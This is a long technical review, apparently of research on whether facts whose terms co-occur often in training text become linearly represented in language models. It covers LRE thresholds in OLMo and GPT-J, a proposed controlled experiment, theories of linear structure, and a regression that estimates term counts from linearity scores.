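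Some of the models trained on the corpus for one pass, and others for two, four or six. After six passes, a model has seen each pair together six times as often as after one, but in the same wordings. Fitting LREs to these models would be an easy way to study repetition without added variety, although the longer runs also improve the models in general. This would only work for common relations, because the models correctly answer about 7 percent of the questions in one large test of factual knowledge, but 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

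In LMEnt, a high co-occurrence count does not guarantee that a model keeps a fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and found that it both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones. It forgot 5.2 percent of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times, and learned 8 percent of those with ten or fewer co-occurrences. How a text refers to the pair may matter too. Among the most common facts, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. This is also only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues propose replacing pronouns with names to test whether it is causal.

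### How to test the threshold

No study appears to have measured the quality of LREs after changing how often subjects and objects appear together, probably mainly because of the cost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes controlled changes to training data as the strongest evidence, but as too expensive for most researchers to attempt at realistic scale.

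A test of the threshold could share a training run with other experiments, which would reduce the cost. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten unrelated experiments in the data.

The simplest experiment would use invented facts, so that the researchers control how often each one appears. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of training at low numerical precision, has a good design for this. It uses biographies of invented people, divided into nine groups that appear at different frequencies. The names and attributes are random, so no group has easier facts than another. But an LRE covers a whole relation, so a test of linearity would need to vary the frequency of relations as well as people.

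Suppose a model's training data includes 48 invented relations, each pairing 100 subjects with 100 different objects. The relations are divided into six groups of eight. Each pair co-occurs 100 times in the first group, and 500, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 times in the others. Extra passages mention the subject or the object alone, so that every name is equally common, appearing 16,000 times. At 50 tokens each, the passages total about 6.5 billion tokens, or 3 percent of a 210-billion-token training run.

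Several other things should stay the same across the groups:

- the length of the names in tokens, with a different first token for every object
- the number of wordings for each fact
- the spread of the passages over the course of training

The researchers could then vary wording and timing separately, in additional relations with a count of 4,000. Some relations would repeat a single text, while others would use many wordings in random order. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used 25 templates for each attribute and found that shuffling the order of the attributes was crucial. Another set of relations would have all its passages in the first tenth of training, to separate the total count from the rate. This would also show whether linearity fades when the passages stop. It might, because *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge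 During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that models forget facts after learning them, and forget faster when the training data contains duplicates.

Invented relations lack the regional patterns that may help with countries, so the run should also include two real relations. The researchers would lower the co-occurrence count for countries and their capitals to a few hundred by replacing documents that mention both with documents that mention only one. They would raise the count for stars and their constellations from about 20 to well above the threshold. Both changes have to begin at the start of training, because replacing the documents after the model already represents capitals linearly would test whether that representation lasts rather than what produces it.

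At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure recall, faithfulness and causality, choosing the layer and the rank on subjects that don't count towards the scores. The main possible results are:

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Causality stays low up to some count and then rises steeply, at a similar count in real and invented relations | Co-occurrence causes linearity, and there is a real threshold |
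| Causality rises steadily with the logarithm of the count | Co-occurrence causes linearity, but the threshold depends on the choice of 0.9 as the cutoff |
| Causality rises with the count only when the wording varies | Co-occurrence helps, but only in varied text |
| Invented relations need many co-occurrences, but capitals stay linear with few | Co-occurrence can cause linearity, but some relations don't need much of it |
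| Causality is about the same at every count | Fame or the type of relation probably explains the original correlation |

One run would not be enough, because Nadkarni and colleagues' results varied so much between identical runs. Using smaller models would make it practical to repeat the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same altered data. A similar series would show whether larger models really need fewer co-occurrences.

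The results would be hardest to interpret if recall and causality rose together. Co-occurrence would then cause linearity, but perhaps only because a model has to learn a relation before it can represent it linearly. Comparing only relations with equal recall would not settle this, because a rare relation that the model recalls well is likely to be unusual in other ways. It would be more informative if recall levelled off at a count of, say, 500 while causality kept rising until 4,000, because that would suggest that a model needs more exposure to represent a relation linearly than to recall it correctly.

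## Why might repeated exposure produce linear structure?

Several theories explain why a model that learns to predict text might develop linear representations, but fewer explain why common relations should be more linear than rare ones. The link between co-occurrence and geometry is clearest for word vectors, where researchers can write it down exactly.

### Word vectors and co-occurrence

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, asked when every pair of words in a relation has the same offset, so that the step from France to Paris equals the step from Iceland to Reykjavik. Their theory covers two popular methods of making word vectors, GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling. Both produce vectors whose dot products approximate a statistic of how often words appear near each other. For skip-gram, this statistic is pointwise mutual information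 (PMI), minus a constant:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

PMI is zero when two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive when they do so more often. Adding log *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the co-occurrence-shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*)² / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

According to their theorem, a set of word pairs shares one offset if and only if:

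- csPMI is the same for every pair, such as France–Paris and Iceland–Reykjavik
- for any two pairs, csPMI between the first words (France–Iceland) equals csPMI between the second words (Paris–Reykjavik)
- the four words of any two pairs lie in one plane

The theory's main assumption is that word vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly. Under its assumptions, the higher the csPMI of two words, the closer together their vectors are. Equal csPMI values therefore make the opposite sides of a four-sided figure of word vectors equal in length, and if the figure is also flat, it can be a parallelogram.

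The following invented counts meet the conditions on csPMI:

| Words | Passages with the first | Passages with the second | Passages with both | Both² / (first × second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Iceland, Reykjavik | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 0.1 |
| France, Iceland | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Paris, Reykjavik | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 0.001 |

The total number of passages cancels out, so csPMI is the logarithm of the last column. France and Paris appear together ten times as often as Iceland and Reykjavik, but the two pairs have the same csPMI because it depends on shares. Paris appears in 20 percent of the passages about France, and France appears in 50 percent of those about Paris, so the product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Doubling the whole corpus would not change csPMI, so the exact theorem has no minimum count.

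Frequency matters once the vectors are imperfect. Training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, and in Wikipedia Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the errors were indeed smaller for such pairs. The csPMI of a rare pair is itself unreliable. If co-occurrences happen at random, a count of *n* typically varies by about √*n*, which shifts csPMI by about 2/√*n*. The shift is 0.45 at 20 co-occurrences, 0.2 at 100 and 0.06 at 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many co-occurrences, so the estimate improves gradually, with no sharp threshold.

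Their results on 14 sets of analogies follow this pattern loosely. A selection:

| Word pairs | Median co-occurrence count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| City and state | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Capital and country (common countries) | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Capital and country (worldwide) | 980 | 93.2% |
| Adjective and comparative | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 50.0% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 9.2% |

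Across all 14 sets, these counts and accuracies have a Spearman correlation of about 0.71. The exceptions mostly fit the theory too. Cities and states appear together most often, but their csPMI varies a lot from pair to pair. Comparatives appear together less often, but their csPMI is more consistent.

Requiring a single offset is much stricter than requiring an LRE, which also has a matrix. Currencies show the difference, since their LRE in GPT-J has a causality of 0.98. The theory therefore suggests why frequency might help, but its counts can't be applied to language models.

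### Linear structure without the pairs themselves

A later theory of word vectors, presented in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on whether the pair's own co-occurrences matter. In its model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words appear together. Pointwise mutual information is then a sum with one term per attribute, and word vectors built from it have exact linear analogies. For example, switching "masculine" to "feminine" adds the same offset to every word's vector.

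Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a co-occurrence table with 65,536 entries. Pairs that differ only in gender, such as king and queen, fill 256 of these entries. Deleting them hardly changes the vectors, because a word's vector depends on how often it appears with all the other words. Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia by setting the co-occurrences of each analogy's own pairs to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly.

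If language models work similarly, the fame of the two names could matter more than how often they appear together. This would fit Nadkarni and colleagues' evidence that documents containing only one of the names also affect recall.

The argument works best for words that share a context. "Paris" and "France" both appear with "Seine" and "Louvre", even in passages that name only Paris or only France. A little-known person and their mother may share almost no context outside the passages that name both, so direct co-occurrences could still be essential for such relations.

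### Linear concepts from next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, move from word vectors to language models. They treat text as the expression of hidden yes-or-no concepts. The words "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settle that the next word is royal, but leave its gender open. The model has a vector **f**(*x*) for each context and a vector **g**(*y*) for each possible next token, and their dot product determines the probability:

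*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*))

The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is therefore **f**(*x*) · (**g**(king) − **g**(queen)). Suppose that the odds of "man" against "woman" are the same, and that this holds in every context that leaves gender open. Both differences then have the same dot product with every such context vector. They must be parallel, at least within the directions that these vectors cover. In general, the theorem requires the model's log-odds for a concept to match the concept's overall log-odds:

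ln [*p̂*(concept off | context) / *p̂*(concept on | context)] = ln [*p*(off) / *p*(on)]

This has to hold whatever the other concepts are. It does if all the concepts are independent, but in real text they rarely are. For example, books on medieval history mention kings far more often than queens, but the imbalance between their mentions of men and women is smaller.

Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict and offer a second argument based on gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. When the context settles the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. An exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the dot product toward more extreme values. If the context vectors stay fixed, the difference vectors for one concept end up pointing the same way, even without matching odds. In simulations with three to seven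 concepts and randomly generated dependencies, the average cosine between these differences was at least 0.97, where 1 means perfectly parallel. LLaMA-2 showed the same tendency much more weakly.

Neither result contains a count. Matched odds assume that the model has already learned the right probabilities, and the argument from gradient descent describes what happens after endless training. A simplified case shows how exposure could come in. Suppose training pushes each difference vector along one shared direction, with a loss of *e*⁻ˣ when it has moved a distance *x*. After an amount of training *t*, it has moved *x* = ln(1 + *t*). Suppose each vector also keeps a random part of length 1 from before training, at right angles to the shared direction and to the other vectors' random parts. The cosine between two vectors is then:

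*x*² / (*x*² + 1)

This is 0.85 at *t* = 10, 0.96 at *t* = 100 and 0.98 at *t* = 1,000. It passes 0.9 at about *t* = 19. If one exposure amounts to 0.01 units of training, reaching 0.9 takes about 1,900 exposures, which happens to be close to the threshold for OLMo-7B. With 0.001 units per exposure, it would take about 19,000. This type of explanation can fit almost any threshold, and it describes a gradual rise.

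### Common and useful directions

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives frequency a more central role. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction, is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. The theory assumes a fixed set of possible interactions between features and a bottleneck with too few dimensions to keep them all. Under these conditions, training favours directions that are common in the data and useful for prediction.

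When directions are at right angles, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. When directions overlap, the theory identifies a subspace that the model preserves as a whole, rather than ranking individual features. The paper tests these predictions in synthetic settings, trained transformers and pretrained language models. In all three, the directions predicted to have the highest priority were the easiest to read out linearly.

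An invented example shows what this could mean for facts. A model has room for two of these three relations:

| Relation | Share of predictions where it matters | Average saving in loss | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Country to currency | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| Star to constellation | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 0.00004 |

The model keeps capitals and currencies. If constellations became ten times as common, their priority would rise to 0.0004 and the model would keep them instead of currencies. A sharp cutoff is possible here, but its location depends on what else could use the same space.

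A co-occurrence count also leaves out how useful the fact is for prediction. If a passage has already mentioned Paris several times, knowing that it is the capital of France barely helps predict the next mention. Thousands of such co-occurrences could matter less than a few hundred in which the model has to predict the name before it has appeared in the passage.

However, commonness is measured as a share of the data, so the theory alone can't explain a threshold in the total count, which the OLMo checkpoints suggest.

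### Facts in the subject's own vector

Ravfogel and colleagues ask how a transformer could store facts efficiently. Their model has to memorise *R* relations for *N* subjects, where each relation matches every subject with a different, randomly chosen answer. Storing each fact separately in the network's weights takes a number of parameters proportional to *N* × *R*. They prove that a one-layer transformer can use its subject vectors instead, and that these need only

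*d* = 6*R* log *N* + 1

dimensions. In the proof, each subject's vector has one block per relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. The logarithm appears because short codes can distinguish many answers, just as 12 binary digits can distinguish 4,096. The rest of the network only has to select the block that the question asks for. A single linear map can read out the same block for every subject, so each relation is linear by construction. In a trained network, the blocks can overlap, and a subject's vector becomes a sum of attribute vectors.

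To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained small transformers on up to 16 relations with 4,096 subjects. With 128 dimensions, the models memorised all 65,536 facts, so the constant in the proof is much larger than necessary. When they froze the subject vectors at their random starting values, the models needed at least 512 dimensions. As they increased the number of subjects with eight relations, the dimension needed grew with log *N* for learned vectors, but much faster, as a power of *N*, for frozen ones.

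Linear maps recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned vectors, but did no better than chance on the frozen ones. When the researchers edited a subject's hidden state to change one answer, the model usually gave the new answer and kept its other answers. They also invented a new set of facts, calculated subject vectors to encode them, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The model answered many of the new questions without further training, so it had learned a general way to select an attribute.

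When the vectors had too few dimensions, between 78 and 84 percent of the wrong answers were correct for the subject but belonged to a different relation, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance.

In these experiments, every relation has 4,096 answers, each belonging to one subject, and linear maps still work. This is evidence against the idea that relations such as company to chief executive are non-linear because they have too many possible answers.

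Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test frequency, because every fact in their experiments is equally common. But the contrast between learned and frozen vectors suggests how exposure might produce linearity. Each time a model reads about a subject, training can adjust its representation of that subject. A subject that rarely appears may keep a nearly random representation, so the model would have to store facts about that subject elsewhere. This explanation is only an extrapolation, particularly because large models build up their representation of a name over several tokens and layers.

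### A property of the predictions or of the weights?

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) compares models whose next-token probabilities are identical after every text. Because these probabilities depend on dot products between context and token vectors, the parts of the context vectors that affect predictions must be the same across models up to an invertible linear map. The other parts can differ arbitrarily.

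They then define linearity for a question *q* about a text *s*, such as whether it is in English:

**f**(*s* followed by *q*) = *A***f**(*s*) + **a**

The equation only has to hold in the directions that matter for the possible answers. *A* and **a** depend on the question but not on the text. If one model has this property, and the directions involved are among those that affect its predictions, every model with identical predictions has it too. Linearity is then a property of the probability distribution the models have learned, not of one set of weights.

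This could help explain why models trained on similar text largely agree on which relations are linear. It would also mean that repeated exposure can affect this sort of linearity only by changing a model's predictions. With more examples, different models should make more similar predictions and therefore have more similar linear structure. For rare facts, predictions may differ from model to model.

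However, the theorem requires exactly identical predictions, which separately trained models never make. It also concerns the last layer, while an LRE starts from a middle layer, which a model could reorganise without changing any predictions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists this mismatch as an open problem: theoretical work explains linear structure in the last layer, but experiments consistently find it stronger in the middle layers.

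Marconato and colleagues also don't explain why linear structure arises in the first place. Their result is about which models share it.

### Does any theory predict a threshold?

None of these theories predicts a count near a thousand. A steep rise during training is more plausible, but most of the theories describe only its end point. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, instead solve the whole course of training for a small linear network. The network learns about red and blue squares and circles. They take the direction from circle to square among red objects and the same direction among blue ones, and call the cosine between them α. Shape is perfectly linear when α is 1. At the end of training:

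α = (1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ))

Here *ν*ₓ measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape itself, and *ν*ᵧ measures the same for the required outputs. If *ν*ₓ is 0.5 and *ν*ᵧ is 0.08, α ends at 0.67, and further training will not raise it to 0.9.

The shape signal at first grows in proportion to its own size, so it rises slowly and then faster, which could look like a threshold. The time it takes to reach a given level is inversely proportional to the strength of shape in the data. If appearing more often made a relation's signal proportionally stronger, the relation would need a roughly fixed total exposure, much as the OLMo checkpoints suggest. But the theory doesn't establish that link, because its four kinds of object are equally common. Yang and colleagues also show that α can fall again during training, in which case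 a relation could pass 0.9 and later drop below it.

The strongest evidence for a sharp threshold is about recall rather than linearity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then tested whether the models could give details such as a person's employer exactly. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30 percent of the training text, but about 80 percent of them when biographies made up 40 percent.

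Another experiment used only some of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each of those appeared more often. Accuracy was almost 40 percent with 56.25 percent of the biographies but close to zero with 62.5 percent, even though each biography appeared only 10 percent less often.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A well-trained model stores a fact only if this reduces its loss more than using the same capacity for other text would. Larger models have less to gain from storing yet more patterns in web text, so they have room for rarer facts. If the loss on web text falls with model size *M* in proportion to *M*⁻ᵅ, where α is now a scaling exponent, the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth storing is:

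*f* ∝ 1 / *M*ᵅ⁺¹

This threshold is a share of the training data rather than a number of exposures. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times, which is more than the number of co-occurrences at which relations become reliably linear in the much larger OLMo-7B. It still recalled almost none of the biographies, because they made up only 20 percent of its training text.

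The number of exposures needed can still be constant when capacity isn't scarce. When biographies made up more than 40 percent of the text, the training time that the 70-million-parameter model needed was inversely proportional to their share, so the required number of exposures stayed the same. Below 40 percent, the required time rose much faster as the share fell. OLMo may have enough capacity for the relations in question and need only enough examples of them.

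Model size allows a rough comparison of the thresholds for recall and linearity. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15 for how the recall threshold falls with model size, while their theory predicted 1.28. By these exponents, a model one seventh the size should need facts to be 9 to 12 times as frequent. OLMo-1B's linearity threshold is only 2.2 times that of OLMo-7B, after about the same amount of training. The linearity thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found therefore don't look like the same effect as the recall thresholds, though the models and data differ too much for a firm conclusion.

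Recall and linearity could still jump at the same point, since a model that has stored almost none of a relation's facts has little to represent linearly. Fitting LREs to models just below and just above one of these recall thresholds would test this.

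## Can linearity be used to estimate how often a term was in the training data?

If common relations tend to be linear, the linearity of a fact in a model should roughly indicate how often its terms appeared in the training text. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a regression, a statistical model that predicts a number from a set of measurements. They fitted it on OLMo-7B, where they knew the true counts, and then applied it to GPT-J, treating that model's training data, the Pile, as unknown. They hope the same method could reveal something about closed-data models, whose weights are public but whose training text is not. For example, they suggest that the presence of relevant LREs could show whether a model had trained on Java code, though they did not try this.

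### Predicting counts from a model's behaviour

Merullo and colleagues tried to predict two different counts for each fact. For the fact that John Lennon sang with the Beatles, the object count is the number of times "The Beatles" appears at all, and the co-occurrence count is the number of times the two names appear together. For each count, they compared two sets of inputs:

- **Language-model inputs** are the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer after a prompt with worked examples, and its accuracy on that prompt, averaged over five trials.
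- **LRE inputs** are these two plus faithfulness, causality, hard causality and the log probability that the LRE gives to the correct answer.

The language-model inputs are included because a model may be more confident about names that appear more often in its training data. If so, there would be no need to fit an LRE.

The regression is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts facts into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether hard causality is above 0.7. It predicts the count for a new fact by averaging the known counts in that fact's group, and the forest averages the predictions of all 100 trees. The forest therefore cannot predict a count outside the range it was fitted on, and it tends to underestimate counts for unusually common terms and overestimate them for unusually rare ones.

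Terms in the same relation often have similar counts. Almost all countries are common in text, for example, while most celebrities' mothers are rare. A regression fitted on some facts from a relation could do well on the others just by learning the relation's typical count. Merullo and colleagues therefore fitted each forest on 23 relations and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for all 24 relations with four random seeds, for a total of 96 fits. They also ensured that no test object appeared in the fitting data.

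This precaution doesn't fully solve the problem, because several relations have countries as subjects or objects. A forest tested on one of them could have learned from the others that such scores usually go with very high counts. Merullo and colleagues observe that predictions are better for relations similar to those in the fitting data, such as those about countries. A stricter test would check whether the regression separates common objects from rare ones within a single relation, but they don't report this.

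They also used only facts with a count above one, so the experiment doesn't test whether the regression can recognise a term that never appeared in the training text.

### How large are the errors?

Merullo and colleagues thought exact counts were too difficult to predict, so they report within-magnitude accuracy, which treats any estimate between 1,000 and 100,000 as correct if the true count is 10,000. With LRE inputs, the forest was right about 70 percent of the time for object counts in OLMo-7B. They describe this as about 30 percent better than with language-model inputs, which seems to mean percentage points. With language-model inputs, the forest did only marginally better than guessing the average.

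They also give the average error in natural logarithms. An error of 2.1 is a factor of *e*²·¹, or about 8:

| Count to predict | Inputs | Average error (natural log) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | LRE | 2.1 | 8 |
| Object | Language model only | 4.2 | 67 |
| Co-occurrence | LRE | 1.9 | 7 |
| Co-occurrence | Language model only | 2.3 | 10 |

For an object that appears 10,000 times, an average-sized error puts the estimate at either about 1,200 or about 82,000 with LRE inputs, and at either about 150 or about 670,000 with language-model inputs alone. Linearity therefore adds a lot of information about object counts, but the estimates are still very rough.

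The errors are smaller for co-occurrence counts because these counts are more tightly clustered, but Merullo and colleagues consider them harder to predict. If two thirds of pairs have counts from 100 to 10,000, a constant guess of 1,000 is within a factor of ten of the true count 67 percent of the time, without any information about the pairs. The forest with LRE inputs beat a constant guess by less than one standard deviation, and Merullo and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is probably too difficult to predict from these inputs.

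This need not contradict their main finding that causality correlates more closely with co-occurrence than with object frequency, because those correlations compare averages for whole relations, while the regression estimates a count for each fact. An LRE covers a whole relation, so it may carry little information about which pairs are common. Object counts also vary more, which leaves more room to improve on a constant guess.

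### Why hard causality helps most

Merullo and colleagues used a permutation test to find out which inputs the forest relied on. They shuffled the values of one input among the facts and measured how much the accuracy fell.

This test can mislead when two inputs contain the same information, because the forest can still get from one what it has lost from the other. Only faithfulness and the LRE's log probability for the correct answer were strongly correlated, so for this test Merullo and colleagues replaced them with a single combined measure that kept 89 percent of their variation.

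Shuffling hard causality lowered accuracy by about 15 percent, and shuffling the combined faithfulness measure lowered it by about 5 percent. Hard causality, the stricter variant, may be more useful than ordinary causality because so many relations score close to 1 on the ordinary version that it barely separates common terms from very common ones. It could also be easier to push a model towards a common name than a rare one. In that case, hard causality would partly measure how readily the model produces a word, whether or not the relation is linear.

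Log probability is a weak input because a model's confidence in an answer reflects how well it has learned the fact more than how common the answer is in general. A model can give a rare word a probability near 1 when the question leaves no real alternative. For example, OLMo-7B usually names the right constellation for a star, although constellation names are rare in its training text.

### From OLMo to GPT-J and back

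For the transfer test, Merullo and colleagues fitted the forest on one model and tested it on the other, again on relations that it had not seen. They used the counts for the second model only to check the estimates. The table gives within-magnitude accuracy as a share:

| Count to predict | Tested on | LRE inputs | Language-model inputs | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.31 ± 0.15 |
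| Object | OLMo | 0.49 ± 0.12 | 0.41 ± 0.09 | 0.41 ± 0.17 |
| Co-occurrence | GPT-J | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.15 |
| Co-occurrence | OLMo | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.16 |

The clearest success is for object counts in GPT-J. The forest with LRE inputs was right about twice as often as the constant guess, and the gap of 0.34 is larger than their combined spread of 0.27. LRE inputs also beat the language-model inputs by 0.23, just more than their combined spread of 0.22.

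For co-occurrence in GPT-J, the lead over the constant guess is 0.19. This is more than either spread alone but less than the two combined, so it is suggestive at best. On OLMo, the lead is 0.08 for objects and 0.01 for co-occurrence, and neither exceeds either of the spreads.

These comparisons may be too strict. Merullo and colleagues don't explain the spreads, but they are probably standard deviations across repeated fits with different held-out relations. If so, the spreads measure how much accuracy varies between tests, and the averages themselves are more certain. LRE inputs also have the highest score in all four rows. Comparing the methods relation by relation would be more informative, since some relations are probably hard for all of them.

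Merullo and colleagues write that the regression transfers with a loss of only about 5 percent. They compare its 65 percent accuracy on GPT-J with the 70 percent they had found within OLMo, so the loss mixes the effect of changing models with any difference in how hard the two test sets are. In the other direction, both accuracies were measured on OLMo. For objects, a forest fitted on OLMo's own counts was right about 70 percent of the time, while one fitted on GPT-J was right 49 percent of the time, a loss of about 20 percentage points. One possible reason is that the counts for GPT-J cover whole documents in the Pile and are less exact, but the test can't show whether this matters.

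### Is the error low?

Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that the regression "achieves low error" even on a different model with different training data, but in the body of the paper they describe some of the predictions as "barely better than the baseline". Taken literally, the second remark covers object counts as well as co-occurrence, which doesn't fit the result for objects in GPT-J. They probably meant only co-occurrence, because in the next sentence they contrast the task with predicting objects alone.

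"Low error" is hard to defend for either count. About one in three estimates of object counts in GPT-J was off by more than a factor of ten, as were about half of those in OLMo. The workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, describes the result more accurately, stating that the regression "can noisily predict" how often a term appeared and calling the signal "weak but significant".

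The baselines are also easy to beat. Someone who wanted to know how common a name was in the Pile could count it in Dolma and adjust for corpus size, without fitting any LREs. Kandpal and colleagues found that co-occurrence counts from different corpora agree closely, so this method might well beat the regression. Merullo and colleagues had the data to make the comparison but don't report one. Linearity would be most valuable if it could be used to detect where a model's training text differs from public corpora, and an average over famous names and places doesn't test that.

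### Australia, Boötes and Princess Diana

The individual estimates show how the regression succeeds and fails. Merullo and colleagues list these object counts for GPT-J, from a forest fitted on OLMo:

| Fact | Estimated object count | True object count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times too low |
| Brazil's language is Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 times too high |
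| Will Smith's mother is Caroline Bright | 59 | 48 | 1.2 times too high |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 times too low |
| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times too low |
| Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times too high |

The estimates range from tens to millions, so the forest does more than return values near the average. It gets very close for both Australia and Caroline Bright, whose counts differ by a factor of about 75,000. But it could do this without much information about the particular term, since three million is a reasonable guess for many countries and a few dozen is reasonable for a celebrity's mother.

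Boötes and Princess Diana are exceptions to such patterns. Both estimates for Diana are too low; most mothers in the dataset are rarely mentioned, while she was one of the most famous women in the world. For Boötes, the forest returned a count more typical of a country or a language. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the low frequency of constellations may be the problem.

A more specific explanation is salience. Arcturus is the brightest star in Boötes, so a text that mentions the constellation is quite likely to mention the star. The model may therefore connect the two names strongly even though neither is common. If most of the strong connections in the fitting data involve common words, a forest would wrongly predict that Boötes is common too. This fits the finding from OLMo 3 that faithfulness is related to the share of a subject's documents that mention the object, which can be high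 even for rare terms.

The two estimates for Diana are more worrying for users of the method. The object, relation and true count are the same, but changing the son from William to Harry lowers the estimate by a factor of 44, from 5,826 to 131. Since the relation has only one LRE, the difference must come from the inputs for each fact, such as how easily an edit changes the answer for Harry.

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the choice of subjects matters. One possible remedy is to average the estimates over all the subjects that share an object. For Diana, averaging on a logarithmic scale gives about 870, which is still 31 times too low. Averaging would work better for Australia, which is the answer for many landmarks, than for parents and chief executives, who are usually the answer for only one or two subjects each.

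The true counts are also imperfect, because they count a particular name. A search for only "Princess Diana" would miss passages that call her "Lady Diana" or "Diana Spencer", and a search for "Boötes" might miss texts that spell the constellation "Bootes". An error by a factor of 346 is much too large for spelling to explain, but it isn't always clear how much of a smaller error comes from the estimate.

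On their poster, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) show three more estimates, all within a factor of three of the true count. The estimate is 57,867 for Brown University, where Emma Watson studied (true count 80,660), 68,523 for the rupee, India's currency (36,055), and 575 for Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia (1,603). The rupee's estimate is higher than Brown University's, although the rupee is less than half as common. The poster's examples also make the method look more accurate than those in the paper, where two of the five in the main table are wrong by a factor of more than 200. Neither set is a random sample, so the accuracy figures are a better guide.

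### Adjusting for the amount of training text

OLMo-7B was trained on much more text than GPT-J, so a word of average popularity appears more often in its training data. Merullo and colleagues adjust for this by scaling by the ratio of total training tokens. They don't spell out the calculation, but presumably they scaled the estimated counts. OLMo was trained on 2.05 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024), and GPT-J on 402 billion, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. The ratio is 5.1, so an estimate of 51,000 on OLMo's scale becomes 10,000 for GPT-J.

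Without this, even a forest that gave the right count on OLMo's scale would give an estimate about five times too high for GPT-J, when the permitted error is a factor of ten.

However, the adjustment assumes that the same linearity scores correspond to the same share of the training text in both models, while the co-occurrence thresholds are total counts. The OLMo checkpoints suggest that the total matters. If about two thousand co-occurrences make a relation linear regardless of how much other text the model is trained on, equally linear relations should have similar counts in OLMo and GPT-J, and dividing by 5.1 would make the estimates too low.

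Dividing OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,998 by 5.1 gives 392, which is 2.8 times lower than GPT-J's actual threshold of 1,097. The unadjusted 1,998 is 1.8 times too high, so it is somewhat closer, but the thresholds are too imprecise for this difference to mean much.

Each idea could be right for different relations. Near the threshold, linearity changes with the count, so a given score may correspond to a similar count in either model. Far above the threshold, causality is already close to 1, so a relation with 50,000 co-occurrences may have nearly the same scores as one with 250,000. The scores then indicate only that the terms are common, and the forest can do no better than predict a typical count for common terms in OLMo's training data. That typical count would be about a fifth as large in a corpus a fifth of the size, so adjusting for corpus size makes sense for these relations, but only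 because their scores no longer depend on the count.

The thresholds also apply to co-occurrence counts, while the regression works best for object counts. No study has found a fixed threshold for how often an object alone must appear for a relation to be linear, so there is less reason to expect object counts to match across models without an adjustment.

Scaling by total tokens also assumes that each term takes up the same share of both corpora. Ai2 trained this version of OLMo in two stages. The last 50 billion tokens came from a higher-quality mix that included all available Wikipedia text but not the main collection of web pages. Encyclopaedic terms such as the names of constellations are probably more common in that mix than in the rest of the training data. The Pile has a different balance of sources from either stage, so a single ratio can't be right for every term.

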